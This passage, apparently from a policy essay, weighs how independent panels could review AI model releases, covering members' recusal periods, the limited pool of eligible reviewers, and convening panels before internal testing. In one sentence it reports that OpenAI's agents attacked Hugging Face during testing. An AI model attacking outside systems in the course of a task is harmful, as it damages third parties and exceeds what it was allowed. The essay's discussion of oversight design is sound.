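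To keep members from hoping for another appointment, the rules might bar them from judging the same developer again for two years. A developer that released four major models a year, each judged by a five-person panel, would then need 40 different people over two years, but only 36 are eligible. With one panel a year, it would need only ten, leaving 26 to draw from. The design can therefore work for an occasional decision about a much more powerful model, but not for every update.

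A panel convened at release would also come too late to prevent harm a model does during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The rules could require a panel before the company's own staff start using a powerful model. But companies test far more models than they release, so the list would run out sooner.
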